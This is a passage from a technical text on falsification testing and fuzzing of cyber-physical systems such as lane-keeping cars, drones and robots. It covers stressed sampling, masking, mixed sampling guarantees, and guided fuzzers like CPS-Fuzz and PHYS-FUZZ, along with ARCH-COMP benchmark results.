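A tester can reasonably do 100 runs at each value of k, starting from k = 1, and stop at the first value with at least five failures. For the car, that will usually be k = 3. The tester can then try k = 2.5, where about 7% of runs fail. The threshold of five depends on how many runs the tester can do. If each run takes an hour, the tester may need a higher failure rate. With a fast simulator, a rate of one in a thousand is enough, so k can stay closer to 1.

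A pilot with no failures is weak evidence. At k = 2, about 8% of pilots of this size would have no failures, even though the true failure rate is 2.4%. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs.

The safety margins from a pilot contain more information than the count of failures. At k = 1, the tester would see no failures but could measure the spread of the final offset, which is about 0.167 m. With a limit of 0.75 m, 5% of runs fail when the spread is about 2.3 times as large, so k should be about 2.3. This extrapolation is exact only because the car responds in proportion to the wind. A drone that switches modes in strong wind may behave quite differently at k = 2.3, so the tester would have to check the estimate with a second pilot.

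With several kinds of disturbance, it makes sense to give each its own k and raise these one at a time before raising them together. If all the disturbances share a single k, most runs may end in the same quick failure. For example, if the GPS error alone is enough to crash the drone, we would learn little about the effects of wind or delays.

### Proposals, training and adversaries

Importance sampling, a method for estimating the nominal failure probability, also draws runs from a substitute distribution, called a proposal. A proposal can have the same formula as a stressed distribution, but it must also be able to produce every failure that p can produce, or the estimate will leave some of them out. The uniform recipe is a legitimate stressed distribution but would make a poor proposal for the car, because it never draws a gust over 0.3 m, and more than half of the failures that the nominal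 wind causes include at least one.

Lipkis and Agogino give the formula for the ideal proposal:

q*(w) = f(w) p(w) / μ

Here f(w) is 1 if the disturbance sequence w leads to failure and 0 otherwise, and μ is the nominal probability of failure. For the car, the formula gives the nominal wind distribution restricted to runs that fail, so every sample is a failure, and failures appear in proportion to their nominal likelihood. Testers can't use the formula directly because it requires μ, which they are trying to estimate. A stressed distribution for falsification can be much cruder.

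Domain randomisation, like fuzzing, varies the simulator at random, but it does so during training to produce a policy that copes with the variations. A fuzzer tests a system that stays fixed. A policy trained under randomised friction may do well when a tester samples friction from the same range, so the tester also needs disturbances that were absent from training.

An adversary that learns goes further than a stressed distribution, because its choices depend on what happened before. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, a reinforcement-learning program picks the disturbances. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, in the version that Lipkis and Agogino use, the program receives

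log p(w) + progress towards failure + a bonus if the system fails

The first term penalizes improbable disturbances, so the program learns to cause failure with the most likely disturbances it can find. Sitorus and colleagues apply the same approach to ships, where the disturbances can be wave and wind loads, sensor noise or hostile vessels. A stressed distribution, by contrast, stays the same no matter how many runs fail.

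### Failures nobody foresaw

The recipes all depend on a tester's guess about what might harm the system. Lipkis and Agogino object that testers commonly bias their sampling by hand towards problems they already suspect, and so risk missing failures that neither they nor the developers foresaw. They propose using reinforcement learning to find the failures first, then sampling around them.

Their first example is a drone whose altitude control has stopped working. Its height changes at random by about 1 m at each of five steps, and it fails if it ends more than 15 m too low. The probability of failure is about 1 in 100 billion, so direct sampling is impractical. A variant of their method that gave the learning program almost no information about the drone found the failure after 100,000 training runs. It then estimated the probability accurately after about 10 million more runs.

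However, this example only weakly supports the objection if the goal is just falsification. If the tester triples the standard deviation, 1.3% of runs fail, so the first failure should come after about 80 runs. To do this, the tester only needs to know that the drone's height varies.

The second example is harder. A drone with several rotors has to hover at the centre of a square that extends 1 unit in each direction, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes it along both axes. The controller can correct only one axis at a time, so it removes a quarter of whichever offset is larger. An engineer wanted it to do nothing when the drone was very close to the centre, but made a sign error. The rule became

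do nothing if | |x| − |y| | < 0.05

This is true near the centre, but also all along the diagonals, where the two offsets are equal. A drone that drifts out along a diagonal gets no correction. Lipkis and Agogino ran about 10 million direct samples without a failure, and point out that testing the limits of each axis separately would not necessarily reveal the fault.

Some of the recipes would also miss the bug. If a tester pushes the drone by 0.1 at every step along one axis, it settles at 0.4 and stays inside the square. Much stronger noise would drive the drone out of the square even with a correct controller, so the tester might not notice the bug. A push of 0.1 along both axes sends the drone along the diagonal and out of the square at the eleventh step. With the correct rule, it would get no further than 0.8 on either axis.

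A tester could find this bug without suspecting anything about diagonals. Suppose each run draws one value for each axis from the list −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and holds both constant. All other noise is switched off, because ordinary noise soon pushes the drone out of the narrow strip where the rule fails. Four of the nine combinations follow a diagonal, so the bug should appear within two or three runs. Few testers would choose this recipe in advance, but if one run in ten used it and the rest used other recipes, the bug would turn up about once in 22 runs.

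Software testers have a systematic way of varying recipes. *Swarm Testing*, by Groce, Zhang and colleagues, leaves a random selection of features out of each test configuration instead of allowing every feature in every test, and reports better coverage and more faults found. Its example is a stack, a data structure where "push" adds items and "pop" removes them. A stack may have a bug that appears only when it overflows, and if a test mixes the two operations, the pops can keep the stack from filling up.

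*Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out*, a blog post about the method, observes that it changes only how often each test comes up and produces none that ordinary random testing couldn't. If the stack has four operations, a random sequence of twelve calls is all pushes about once in 17 million tests. When a coin toss decides whether to include each operation, one configuration in 16 allows only pushes. The twelve leftward gusts are rare for much the same reason, and a fuzzer can apply the same remedy. For each run, it can toss a coin for every disturbance to decide whether to include it, and another to decide whether to hold it constant.

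This only partly answers the objection. The coin tosses can combine disturbances in ways nobody thought of, but they can't add a disturbance the tester left off the list. If the simulator has no setting for a lasting sensor bias, no choice of recipe will test one. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, since the learning program can only choose values for the disturbances the tester has given it. It may also explore less widely than its independence from human guesses suggests. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) names this as the method's main drawback.

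## Why stressed sampling finds failures sooner, and when it does not

Testers use a stressed distribution to find a first failure sooner. This can shorten the wait greatly, but only if harsh runs fail more often than ordinary ones, as they do for the lane-keeping car in strong wind. Some faults appear less often in harsh runs, and stressed sampling takes longer to find those.

### The wait for a first failure

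Suppose each run fails with probability P, whatever happened in the others. The tester does one run. If it passes, which has probability 1 − P, the wait starts again from the beginning. The average number of runs up to and including the first failure, N, therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − P) N

which gives N = 1/P. The actual wait varies widely around this average. When P is small, the first failure takes more than 1/P runs about 37% of the time, and more than 3/P runs about 5% of the time.

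Direct sampling usually takes many runs to find a failure because most of its runs stay near ordinary conditions. For the lane-keeping car, 95% of runs in nominal wind end within 0.33 m of the centre, less than halfway to the limit of 0.75 m. Even the worst of 1,000 runs will typically end about 0.57 m from the centre.

If failures lie in the tails of the distribution, a wider distribution puts more probability on them. When the tester makes the gusts stronger, the car's final offset spreads out in proportion, so the 0.75 m limit is fewer standard deviations away.

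| Standard deviation of each gust | Distance to the limit, in standard deviations of the final offset | Average runs to the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m (nominal) | 4.5 | 147,000 |
| 0.15 m | 3 | 370 |
| 0.2 m | 2.25 | 41 |
| 0.3 m | 1.5 | 7 or 8 |

A tester has about a 7% chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 runs with nominal wind, but a 94% chance in 20 runs with the gusts tripled.

The saving is this large because, for a normal distribution, the chance of landing more than a standard deviations from the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−a²/2). Doubling the noise halves a, which divides the exponent by four. The safer the system, the more the tester gains:

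- With a limit at 3 standard deviations, doubling the noise cuts the average wait from 370 runs to 7 or 8.
- With a limit at 6 standard deviations, it cuts the wait from about 500 million runs to 370.

Widening the nominal distribution helps much less if it already has heavy tails. If the car's gusts followed a Cauchy distribution, doubling their scale would at most double the failure rate, and so at best halve the wait for a failure. The errors of a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally far off may be closer to a Cauchy distribution than to a normal one.

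### Which failures become more likely

Stressed sampling makes a failing sequence of gusts more likely only if the sequence contains enough strong gusts. When the tester doubles the standard deviation, the probability density of a gust near zero halves, so a sequence of 50 very small gusts becomes 2^50 times less likely.

If σ is the nominal standard deviation, a sequence of 50 normally distributed gusts is more likely under doubled wind than under nominal wind only if the sum of their squares is above about 92σ². That sum is about 50σ² for a typical run in nominal wind and about 71σ² for a typical failure in nominal wind. So most failures that the car would have in use become less likely under stress, a typical one by a factor of about 3,000.

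The overall failure rate still rises about 3,600-fold, because doubling the wind produces many other sequences that also push the car out of its lane. This is enough for falsification, where any failure counts. But the argument for stressed sampling requires more than failures lying in the tails. The harsher sequences must also fail more often than the ordinary ones they replace. They do for the car, because stronger gusts always spread its final position more widely.

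### A filter that rejects large errors

Control software often discards sensor readings that look implausible. Suppose a filter in the car's software rejects any reading with an error of more than two nominal standard deviations. If the filter accepts the first 20 readings, the software switches to a different position estimator, which contains a fault.

Under nominal noise, each reading has a 95.4% chance of passing the filter, so the chance that all 20 pass is 0.954^20, or about 39%. If the tester doubles the noise, the filter's limit is one standard deviation away. Each reading then has a 68.3% chance of passing, and the chance that all 20 pass falls to 0.683^20, or about 0.05%. If the tester triples the noise, the chance that all 20 pass is less than one in a million.

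Now suppose the faulty code causes a failure in one in every 1,000 runs that reach it. Direct sampling will find the failure after about 2,500 runs on average. Doubling the noise raises that average to about 2 million runs, and tripling it raises the average to more than a billion. A tester who doubles the noise to save time will almost certainly miss the failure and may conclude that the software is sound.

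Any safety feature that reacts to harsh conditions can have the same effect. A drone that lands itself in strong wind will spend most of a harsh test campaign landing, so the tester will learn little about how it flies.

Adding noise is the wrong way to stress this filter, but holding the error constant works. If the tester draws one error from the nominal distribution and applies it to all 20 readings, they all pass the filter 95% of the time. However, a tester who doesn't know about the filter has no particular reason to choose a constant error over added noise.

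### Crashes that mask other faults

Stress can also hide a fault unrelated to the disturbance, which is called masking. Harsh runs tend to end early in a crude crash, before a fault that appears only late in a run can occur.

Suppose the simulation now stops as soon as the car is more than 0.75 m from the centre. At the end of step 50, the software loads a new section of map, and one time in 1,000 it loads the wrong one, regardless of the wind. In nominal wind, more than 99.9% of runs reach the map change, so it takes about 1,000 runs on average to find the error. With the gusts tripled, only about 3.6% of runs get that far, so it takes about 28,000 runs on average, and more than 26,000 of them produce reports of the car leaving its lane.

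The tester can reduce masking by applying the stress later. If the wind is nominal for the first 40 steps and tripled for the last ten, about 54% of runs reach the map change. SaFUZZ, the small-drone fuzzer, times its commands in a similar way. Repairing the crude fault first and letting the simulation continue after a failure, where that makes sense, also help.

Masking is easier to detect than the effect of the filter. A tester who records how far each run got can see if the fuzzer rarely reaches the last part of a mission. To detect the filter's effect, the tester would have to record which parts of the software each run used, which is often impossible with a black box.

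### Mixing nominal and stressed runs

The tester can guard against both problems by drawing half the runs from the nominal distribution. This at most doubles the wait for anything that direct sampling would find. To see why, take any fault, and let p and q be the chances that a nominal run and a stressed run reveal it. A run from the mixture reveals it with probability

½p + ½q ≥ ½p

so the average wait is at most 2/p, twice that of direct sampling. The inequality holds however badly the tester chose the stressed distribution.

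The same reasoning covers any number of stress levels. If the tester divides the runs equally among K levels, with chances q₁ to q_K of revealing the fault, the mixture reveals it with probability

(q₁ + … + q_K)/K ≥ (the largest of them)/K

so the wait is at most K times as long as it would be at the best level. The tester does not have to know which level is best, and it can be a different level for each fault.

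The table shows a half-and-half mixture applied to the three faults described so far. The tester triples the sensor noise in the middle row and the wind in the other two.

| Fault | Nominal runs only | Tripled disturbance only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pushes the car out of its lane | 147,000 | 7 or 8 | 15 |
| Faulty code needs 20 accepted readings | 2,500 | 1.3 billion | 5,100 |
| Software loads the wrong map after step 50 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 1,900 |

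(Average number of runs until the fault appears.)

The mixture is never the fastest choice, but it is always close to the fastest. Direct sampling would be about 10,000 times slower on the first fault, and purely stressed sampling would be about 250,000 times slower on the second.

The tester has to choose one noise level for each whole run. Suppose a fuzzer instead tosses a coin before every sensor reading to decide whether that reading gets nominal or doubled noise. Each reading then has about an 82% chance of passing the filter, and all 20 pass in only 1.8% of runs, compared with about 20% when the coin is tossed once per run. Tossing it before every reading loses the guarantee because almost no run then has nominal noise on every reading.

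The tester also has to keep going after the first failure. In the mixture, the first failure will usually be a lane departure, and a campaign that stops there will miss the other two faults.

Dividing the runs equally among K combinations of disturbance levels can make the wait for a failure up to K times as long as with the best combination. That matters little when K is small, but K grows quickly if each kind of disturbance has its own level. Four levels for each of five disturbances give 1,024 combinations. It's more sensible to reserve half the runs for nominal conditions and divide the rest among a few combinations. The wait is then at most twice that of direct sampling, however the tester uses the other half.

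The guarantee is only relative. A mixture can't find a fault quickly if every distribution in it is slow to find that fault.

### Experiments with extreme inputs

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have tested a simple kind of stress in which every input is set to its lowest or highest allowed value. The idea came from an odd result with SNOBFIT, a search program that normally uses the safety margins of earlier runs to choose the next input. When the researchers gave it only the pass or fail result of each run, it tended to try values near the ends of the allowed ranges. It did as well as or better than Nelder-Mead, a search method that used the margins.

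Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, followed this up by comparing three ways of choosing inputs without learning from earlier runs:

- Corner sampling sets every input value to its lower or upper limit. With n values there are 2^n such combinations, or corners.
- Random sampling draws every value uniformly from its allowed range.
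- Mixed sampling alternates between the two, starting with a corner.

The experiments used the benchmarks from ARCH, a 2019 falsification competition, and three other systems. The benchmarks include an automatic transmission, a line of five cars, a wind turbine and the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16. Each requirement had 20 attempts, with up to 1,000 simulations per attempt.

Random sampling succeeded more often than corner sampling, but corner sampling needed far fewer simulations when it worked. Mixed sampling found failures for more requirements than either method alone. This fits the mixture guarantee, since alternating between the methods covers every requirement that either can handle and at most doubles the wait for a failure compared with using one method alone.

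A second paper, *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022), gives success rates for mixed sampling with the same budget and number of attempts. The table shows a selection. The last column is for line search, which, unlike mixed sampling, uses earlier results. It is included to check that there was a failure to find.

| System and requirement | Input values to choose | Mixed sampling | Line search |
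|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars, no. 2 | 40 | 100% (1 run) | 90% (304 runs) |
| Transmission, no. 2 | 40 | 100% (3 runs) | 100% (187 runs) |
| Transmission, no. 7, simple inputs | 8 | 100% (130 runs) | 100% (13 runs) |
| Transmission, no. 7, detailed inputs | 40 | 0% | 100% (121 runs) |
| Magnet controller, no. 2, 12 segments | 12 | 100% (83 runs) | 80% (253 runs) |
| Magnet controller, no. 2, 3 segments | 3 | 0% | 45% (400 runs) |
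| Signal converter, narrowest input range | 4 | 0% | 100% (249 runs) |
| F-16 collision avoidance | 3 | 5% (767 runs) | 65% (530 runs) |

(Share of the 20 attempts that found a failure, with the average number of runs in successful attempts.)

In its best results, mixed sampling needed only one to three runs to find a failure for the first two requirements, even though 40 values give about a trillion corners. Either a large share of the corners fail or the program tried them in a lucky order. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018), which describes a different search method, also reports finding failures at extreme inputs immediately. It attributes the method's success to the fact that, in many of these problems, a large share of the possible inputs cause a failure.

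The signal converter benchmark gives the most direct evidence that stress helps find failures sooner. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) describes three versions that differ only in the allowed range of the input signal, which is ±0.35, ±0.40 or ±0.45. Mixed sampling found no failures in 20 attempts at ±0.35. Widening the range by about a seventh, to ±0.40, was enough for it to find failures in fewer simulations than the search methods needed, and it did so again at ±0.45.

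Requirement 7 of the transmission is a real counterpart to the filter. The inputs are the throttle and the brake. The requirement limits the car's speed early in the run, but only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. A run with hard acceleration throughout breaks that condition and passes automatically. To cause a failure, the car has to exceed the speed limit while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for the full 30 seconds.

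In the simple version of this test, the throttle takes three values during a run, and mixed sampling found the failure in every attempt. In the detailed version, the throttle takes 20 values, a dozen or more of them in the first 30 seconds, and one high value among them can make the run pass. Mixed sampling found no failure in any of its 20 attempts at this version. This is probably the same effect as in the filter example, where three readings with doubled noise would all pass 32% of the time but 20 would all pass only 0.05% of the time. Requirements 8 and 9, which have the same form, gave the same result with detailed inputs.

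Random sampling didn't help here because it isn't mild enough. A uniform draw between zero and full throttle is above half throttle half the time. The mixture guarantee helps only if one of the distributions in the mixture is mild, and neither of these was. Ramezani and colleagues also tried a search method that starts out biased towards extreme values and gradually reduces that bias to zero. On the three transmission requirements with detailed inputs, it succeeded in 5%, 0% and 0% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for a search without the bias.

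Stressed sampling failed on the magnet controller for another reason. The software holds a magnet above an electromagnet at a height that the input specifies. In the version with three input values, failures occur in a small region close to the limits, with at least some of the values at a limit. Corner sampling covers only the eight combinations where every value is at a limit, and a uniform draw almost never puts a value exactly at a limit. A tester could add a third recipe that tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to set it to a limit or draw it from the range. This would produce combinations with only some values at a limit, though the failure region may still be too small to hit quickly.

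The success rates should be read with some caution. The second paper groups the benchmarks by difficulty, and mixed sampling has a 100% success rate on the easy problems because that is roughly how the paper defines them. The two papers also differ slightly on the F-16. The first lists it among the systems that neither corners nor random values could falsify, but in the second, mixed sampling succeeded once in 20 attempts. So "could not falsify" sometimes means that a failure was too rare for a budget of 1,000 runs.

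A larger limitation is that none of these experiments uses a nominal distribution. Under uniform sampling, flooring the accelerator is at least as likely as gentle driving, so uniform sampling is already stressed sampling. The experiments compare two kinds of stressed sampling and a mixture of them, but they don't measure how much time any of the three would save over direct sampling. This section's evidence on that is the lane-keeping car calculation.

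Extreme input values can also miss a failure if their timing is wrong. In the first Chalmers comparison, no method found a failure in the benchmark of a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, although earlier work had shown that one exists. According to *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024), the known failure occurs when the input alternates between its two extremes at regular intervals. The first comparison did include extreme values, but it divided each run into 12 or 20 equal segments and chose the value for each segment separately.

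This failure led the team to try a generator that produces regular pulses. It needs at most five numbers: the low value, the high value, the time between pulses, their width and the delay before the first one. Depending on these numbers, the input can switch rapidly, step once or stay constant. Combined with a search method that learns from earlier runs, the pulse generator found a failure in at least one of five attempts on every benchmark problem, including the steam condenser.

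## Blind sampling and guided search

A blind fuzzer, such as Miller's, draws every test independently, while a guided fuzzer, such as the Chalmers team's final method, uses earlier results to choose the next test. On some ordinary programs, guidance cuts the number of tries needed from billions to thousands. On systems that sense and react, the gains are usually much smaller, and random sampling has matched or beaten guided tools in several comparisons.

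### A crash behind four bytes

*Lec 25*, a university lecture on fuzzing (Kim, 2026), describes a small program that reads four bytes and crashes only if they are DE, AD, BE and EF in hexadecimal. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, and a blind fuzzer needs that many tries on average to trigger the crash.

The program checks the bytes one at a time and stops checking at the first wrong one. An input with the correct first byte therefore reaches code that other inputs don't. The fuzzer detects this using a short routine that a special compiler inserts at the start of every block of code. The routine records each jump from one block to the next. The fuzzer starts from any four-byte input, changes one byte at random and runs the program. If the run reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps the changed input and makes its next change to that.

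The fuzzer picks the right position one time in 4 and the right value one time in 256, so it takes 1,024 tries on average to find the first byte. Each of the other three bytes takes just as long, which makes about 4,100 tries in total, about a millionth of what blind sampling needs. If the fuzzer chooses evenly among all the inputs it has kept instead of always working from the newest, the total rises to about 10,000.

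This saving depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes reaches no more code than an input with none, so the feedback can't guide the search.

### Why code coverage works badly for controllers

The lane-keeping controller applies a single rule at every step. The first step executes all of its code, so later steps and runs add no coverage, whether the car stays in the centre or leaves the lane. Larger control programs have more branches, and code coverage can help testers reach rarely used modes. Within a mode, though, the software often repeats the same calculations whether the machine is safe or about to crash. Code coverage does not measure the speeds, distances and angles that distinguish the two cases.

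In *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues tried AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, on this kind of system and got too few usable tests. They attribute this mainly to AFL's need to insert recording routines into the code, which testers can't do with a black box. Program fuzzers also tend to change inputs by flipping bits or shuffling bytes, which makes little sense for a sequence of driving commands.

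### Guiding a search by the safety margin

A fuzzer for a closed-loop system can use the physical outcome of each run as feedback. The safety margin is the obvious choice, because the tester has to work it out from the specification anyway. Suppose a fuzzer tests the lane-keeping car in nominal wind and saves only its most dangerous run so far. It repeats five steps:

1. Select. The fuzzer takes the saved run, in which the car ended 0.20 m to the left of the centre.
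2. Mutate. It replaces one of the 50 gusts with a new draw from the nominal distribution. For example, it changes the third-last gust from −0.05 m to 0.12 m.
3. Run. It simulates the car with the new sequence. The third-last gust has a weight of 0.64, so the car ends 0.11 m further left, at 0.31 m.
4. Score. The safety margin is 0.75 − 0.31, or 0.44 m. Before the change it was 0.55 m.
5. Keep. The margin is smaller, so the new run replaces the old one. If it had grown, the fuzzer would have discarded the new run.

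The fuzzer keeps only changes that push the car further left, so each gust ends up as roughly the strongest leftward draw of all those tried for it. The strongest of ten draws averages about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.15 m, and a steady push of that size takes the car to the limit. Each gust therefore needs about nine new draws after its first, so we estimate about 450 runs for all 50 gusts.

Direct sampling needs 147,000 runs on average to find a failure, so guiding the search by the margin saves many runs. But blind sampling with the gusts tripled needs only 7 or 8, because each new run has a 13% chance of failing. Adding guidance to the tripled wind would slow the tester down. Changing one gust at a time moves the car less than 2 cm closer to the limit per run on average, so a search from a typical starting point would take 20 runs or more.

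Guided search is most useful when failures remain rare even under stress, or when the tester wants to find failures caused by fairly ordinary gusts. It also biases the results, because it produces failures much more often than they would occur in use.

### Covering the racetrack

A fuzzer that always works from its most dangerous run may keep finding the same failure. Sheikhi and colleagues designed CPS-Fuzz to find a variety of failures. They tested it on F1TENTH, a simulator for autonomous racing, where it changed the cars' speeds to make them hit each other or the edge of the track.

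CPS-Fuzz selects the saved run it has used least often. It then finds the stretch of track where it has found the fewest crashes, and inserts, deletes or replaces commands only for that stretch. If the new run ends without a crash, CPS-Fuzz saves it as a starting point for later tests.

A coverage score measures how well the crashes are spread around the lap. Each crash gets a bell curve centred on the point where it happened, with an area of 1 and a standard deviation of 1% of the lap. The score is the area under the upper outline of all the curves. Two crashes far apart score 2, two at the same point score 1, and two that are 2% of a lap apart score about 1.7. The highest possible score is about 40.

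Sheikhi and colleagues compared CPS-Fuzz with random testing and two existing Python tools, Atheris and Hypothesis. Atheris uses code coverage. Hypothesis generates inputs, typically at random, to break a stated property, which in this case was the absence of collisions. Each tool had 10,000 seconds of simulated driving, and the table gives medians over five repetitions.

| Fuzzer | Tests | Tests that crashed | Coverage score | Where most crashes happened |
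|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS-Fuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.1 | Around most of the lap |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.3 | First 40% of the lap |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 90% | 13.5 | First 40% of the lap |
| Atheris | 635 | 44% | 3.3 | First 15% of the lap |

Random testing crashed the cars in most of its tests, so it would have been the better choice for falsification alone. But those crashes came early and kept it from testing the rest of the track, which is the masking described in the previous section. CPS-Fuzz reduces this masking by building on runs without crashes.

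CPS-Fuzz had an advantage in this comparison because it guides its search with the same score that the study uses to rank the tools. It also led on a separate count of distinct crash sites, with 12 against 8 for Hypothesis, 4 for random testing and 1 for Atheris. That count is flawed too, because groups of crashes merge as a fuzzer finds more of them. The poor result for Atheris doesn't show that code coverage is a poor guide, since Sheikhi and colleagues attribute the result largely to byte-level changes and didn't test code coverage with more suitable ones.

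### PHYS-FUZZ and the Husky robot

In *Fuzzing Mobile Robot Environments for Fast and Automated Crash Detection*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan tested guided search on the Husky, a wheeled robot about a metre long that senses obstacles by laser. In their simulation, the robot starts inside a U-shaped barrier and has to drive to the middle of a second one 10 m away. The second barrier can be in any of eight directions and face any of eight ways. Each barrier has three possible widths and three possible depths. This gives 8 × 8 × 3^4 = 5,184 scenarios, all of which the robot can physically complete.

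The same scenario can end differently each time, so Woodlief and colleagues ran each one five times and stored the results. Of the 25,920 runs, 82.9% succeeded, 5.17% ended in a collision, and in 11.8% the robot gave up. The remaining 22 runs didn't finish. The team then let three methods choose scenarios, and looked up the stored results each time. This way, all three faced exactly the same outcomes:

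- Random selection ignores earlier results.
- BASE-FUZZ learns which scenarios tend to fail, using only pass or fail. It treats each setting as a label, so a barrier at 0° is no more similar to one at 45° than to one at 180°.
- PHYS-FUZZ also uses physical measurements. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 350° and 0° count as close together, and adds the total amount of turning on the robot's shortest path.

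PHYS-FUZZ replaces pass or fail with a score for how close the robot came to a collision. At every moment, it calculates how many seconds remain before impact, up to a limit of 10. It finds the one-second stretch with the lowest average, v, and converts it to

score = 10 (1 − e^(−v/5))

A collision scores 0. The score is more sensitive at the dangerous end of the scale, so going from 0 to 1 second adds 1.8, while going from 9 to 10 seconds adds only 0.3.

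Both fuzzers predict the score of an untested scenario from the scores of the most similar scenarios they have already run. They run the 50 scenarios predicted to be most dangerous, update their predictions with the results, and repeat. Neither fuzzer mutates scenarios, because the list of scenarios is fixed.

Over seven days of computing time, PHYS-FUZZ found 56.5% more failures than random selection but only 7.0% more than BASE-FUZZ. If random selection had found 100 failures, BASE-FUZZ would have found about 146 and PHYS-FUZZ about 157. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from pass-or-fail results, and the physical measurements added little.

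Woodlief and colleagues point out that BASE-FUZZ can't learn until a collision occurs, while PHYS-FUZZ can learn from near misses. In this experiment, a random batch of 50 scenarios with five runs each contains about 13 collisions, so BASE-FUZZ could start learning almost immediately. Near misses would matter more for a robot that collided once in 100,000 runs, but the experiment didn't include one.

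### When the margin misleads

A search guided by the safety margin works only if the margin shrinks as a run gets closer to failure. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) give three examples in which it doesn't, or does so poorly. They used CMA-ES, a common search method, on the automatic transmission from the ARCH benchmarks.

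When the requirement concerned only engine speed, 12 of 50 searches had found a failure after 2,500 simulations. Ernst and Fejlek then added a second requirement about the car's speed, and none of the 50 searches succeeded, even though the same failure was still there.

When a run must satisfy two requirements at once, its margin is the smaller of the two margins. Car speed is typically in the tens and engine speed in the thousands, so the car-speed margin is usually smaller. The search therefore focuses on car speed, although the failure involves the engine.

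Their third example includes the gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Small changes to the throttle usually leave the gear as it was, so the margin doesn't change either, and CMA-ES almost always stops immediately. The lane-keeping car's sensor filter would cause a similar problem. A run in which the filter accepts 19 readings needn't end any closer to the edge of the lane than one in which it accepts five, so the margin doesn't indicate when a run is close to reaching the faulty code.

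Ernst and Fejlek propose a search guided by random targets instead of the margin. Each target is a combination of outputs the system might produce, such as a speed, gear and time. The search finds the earlier run that came closest to the target, changes that run's input at random and saves the result. Runs in little-explored regions are the closest match for more targets, so the search selects them more often. This is similar to what CPS-Fuzz does on the racetrack, except that it doesn't need to find crashes first.

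### Guided tools against random sampling

ARCH, whose 2019 benchmarks the Chalmers team used, holds its competition every year. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) both list results for uniform random sampling next to those of the guided tools. The rules call for ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

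Random sampling did surprisingly well in the version of the competition with a fixed input format. Of the 22 requirements it had results for, it broke 15 in all ten attempts and another three in six or eight of the ten. It never broke the remaining four.

The table compares it with five guided tools on six requirements, numbered as in the previous section. The results for FReaK are from 2025, because it didn't take part in 2026.

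| System and requirement | Random | ATheNA | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, no. 1 | None | None | 473 (8 of 10) | 31 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Transmission, no. 6 | 48 | 119 | 40 | 23 | 161 | 103 |
| Transmission, no. 8 | 472 | 294 (9 of 10) | 252 | 53 | 317 (9 of 10) | 17 |
| Line of cars, no. 2 | 12 | 84 | None | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Line of cars, no. 4 | None | 557 (1 of 10) | 523 (8 of 10) | 44 (8 of 10) | No result | 1,350 |
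| Line of cars, no. 5 | 37 | 92 | 52 | 4.5 | 251 (7 of 10) | 48 |

(Average number of runs in successful attempts. All ten attempts succeeded unless the table gives another number.)

ATheNA combines the safety margin with a second score, which its developers wrote by hand for each requirement after studying the system. It still needed more runs than random sampling on 9 of the 15 requirements that random sampling always broke. ForeSee searches on one part of a requirement at a time to avoid the problem of mismatched scales. It broke several requirements that random sampling never broke, including the two in the table. But in 2026 it failed to break requirement 2 for the line of cars in all ten attempts, while random sampling broke it in about 12 runs.

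CRLFal gives the best evidence for guided search. It trains a reinforcement-learning program to choose the inputs, as adaptive stress testing does, and rewards each step by how much it contributes to a violation. It was faster than random sampling on ten of the 13 requirements that it attempted and that random sampling always broke.

FReaK fits a simplified model to the runs it has done so far, calculates the most dangerous run according to this model, and tries it on the real system. On requirement 8 for the transmission, this cut the average number of runs from 472 to 17, but on requirement 6, FReaK took about twice as long as random sampling.

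GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs based on the requirement and the margins of earlier tests. In all ten attempts, its first test broke requirement 1 for the transmission, which limits the car's speed in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle without braking is the natural input to try, but uniform sampling rarely keeps the throttle that high for long enough. However, the benchmark is more than ten years old and the prompts use its original signal names, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. GLLMPro failed to break requirement 5 for the line of cars in three of ten attempts, while random sampling always broke it.

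Neither report names a winner. The participants ran the tools on their own computers, and some adjusted their settings for each requirement. The run counts also exclude the time a tool spends deciding what to try next. The random baseline is still useful to anyone choosing a tool. If random sampling breaks a requirement in 20 runs, a guided tool can save at most 19 runs.

The competition also includes problems too hard for both approaches. The organisers added five artificial systems in 2025, and no tool that tried the second one made it fail in either year.

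### MDPFuzz and its replication

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) presents a fuzzer for learned policies, named after the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Each test is a starting state, such as the initial positions of vehicles. The policy then runs on its own, and the environment gives it a total reward for how well it did.

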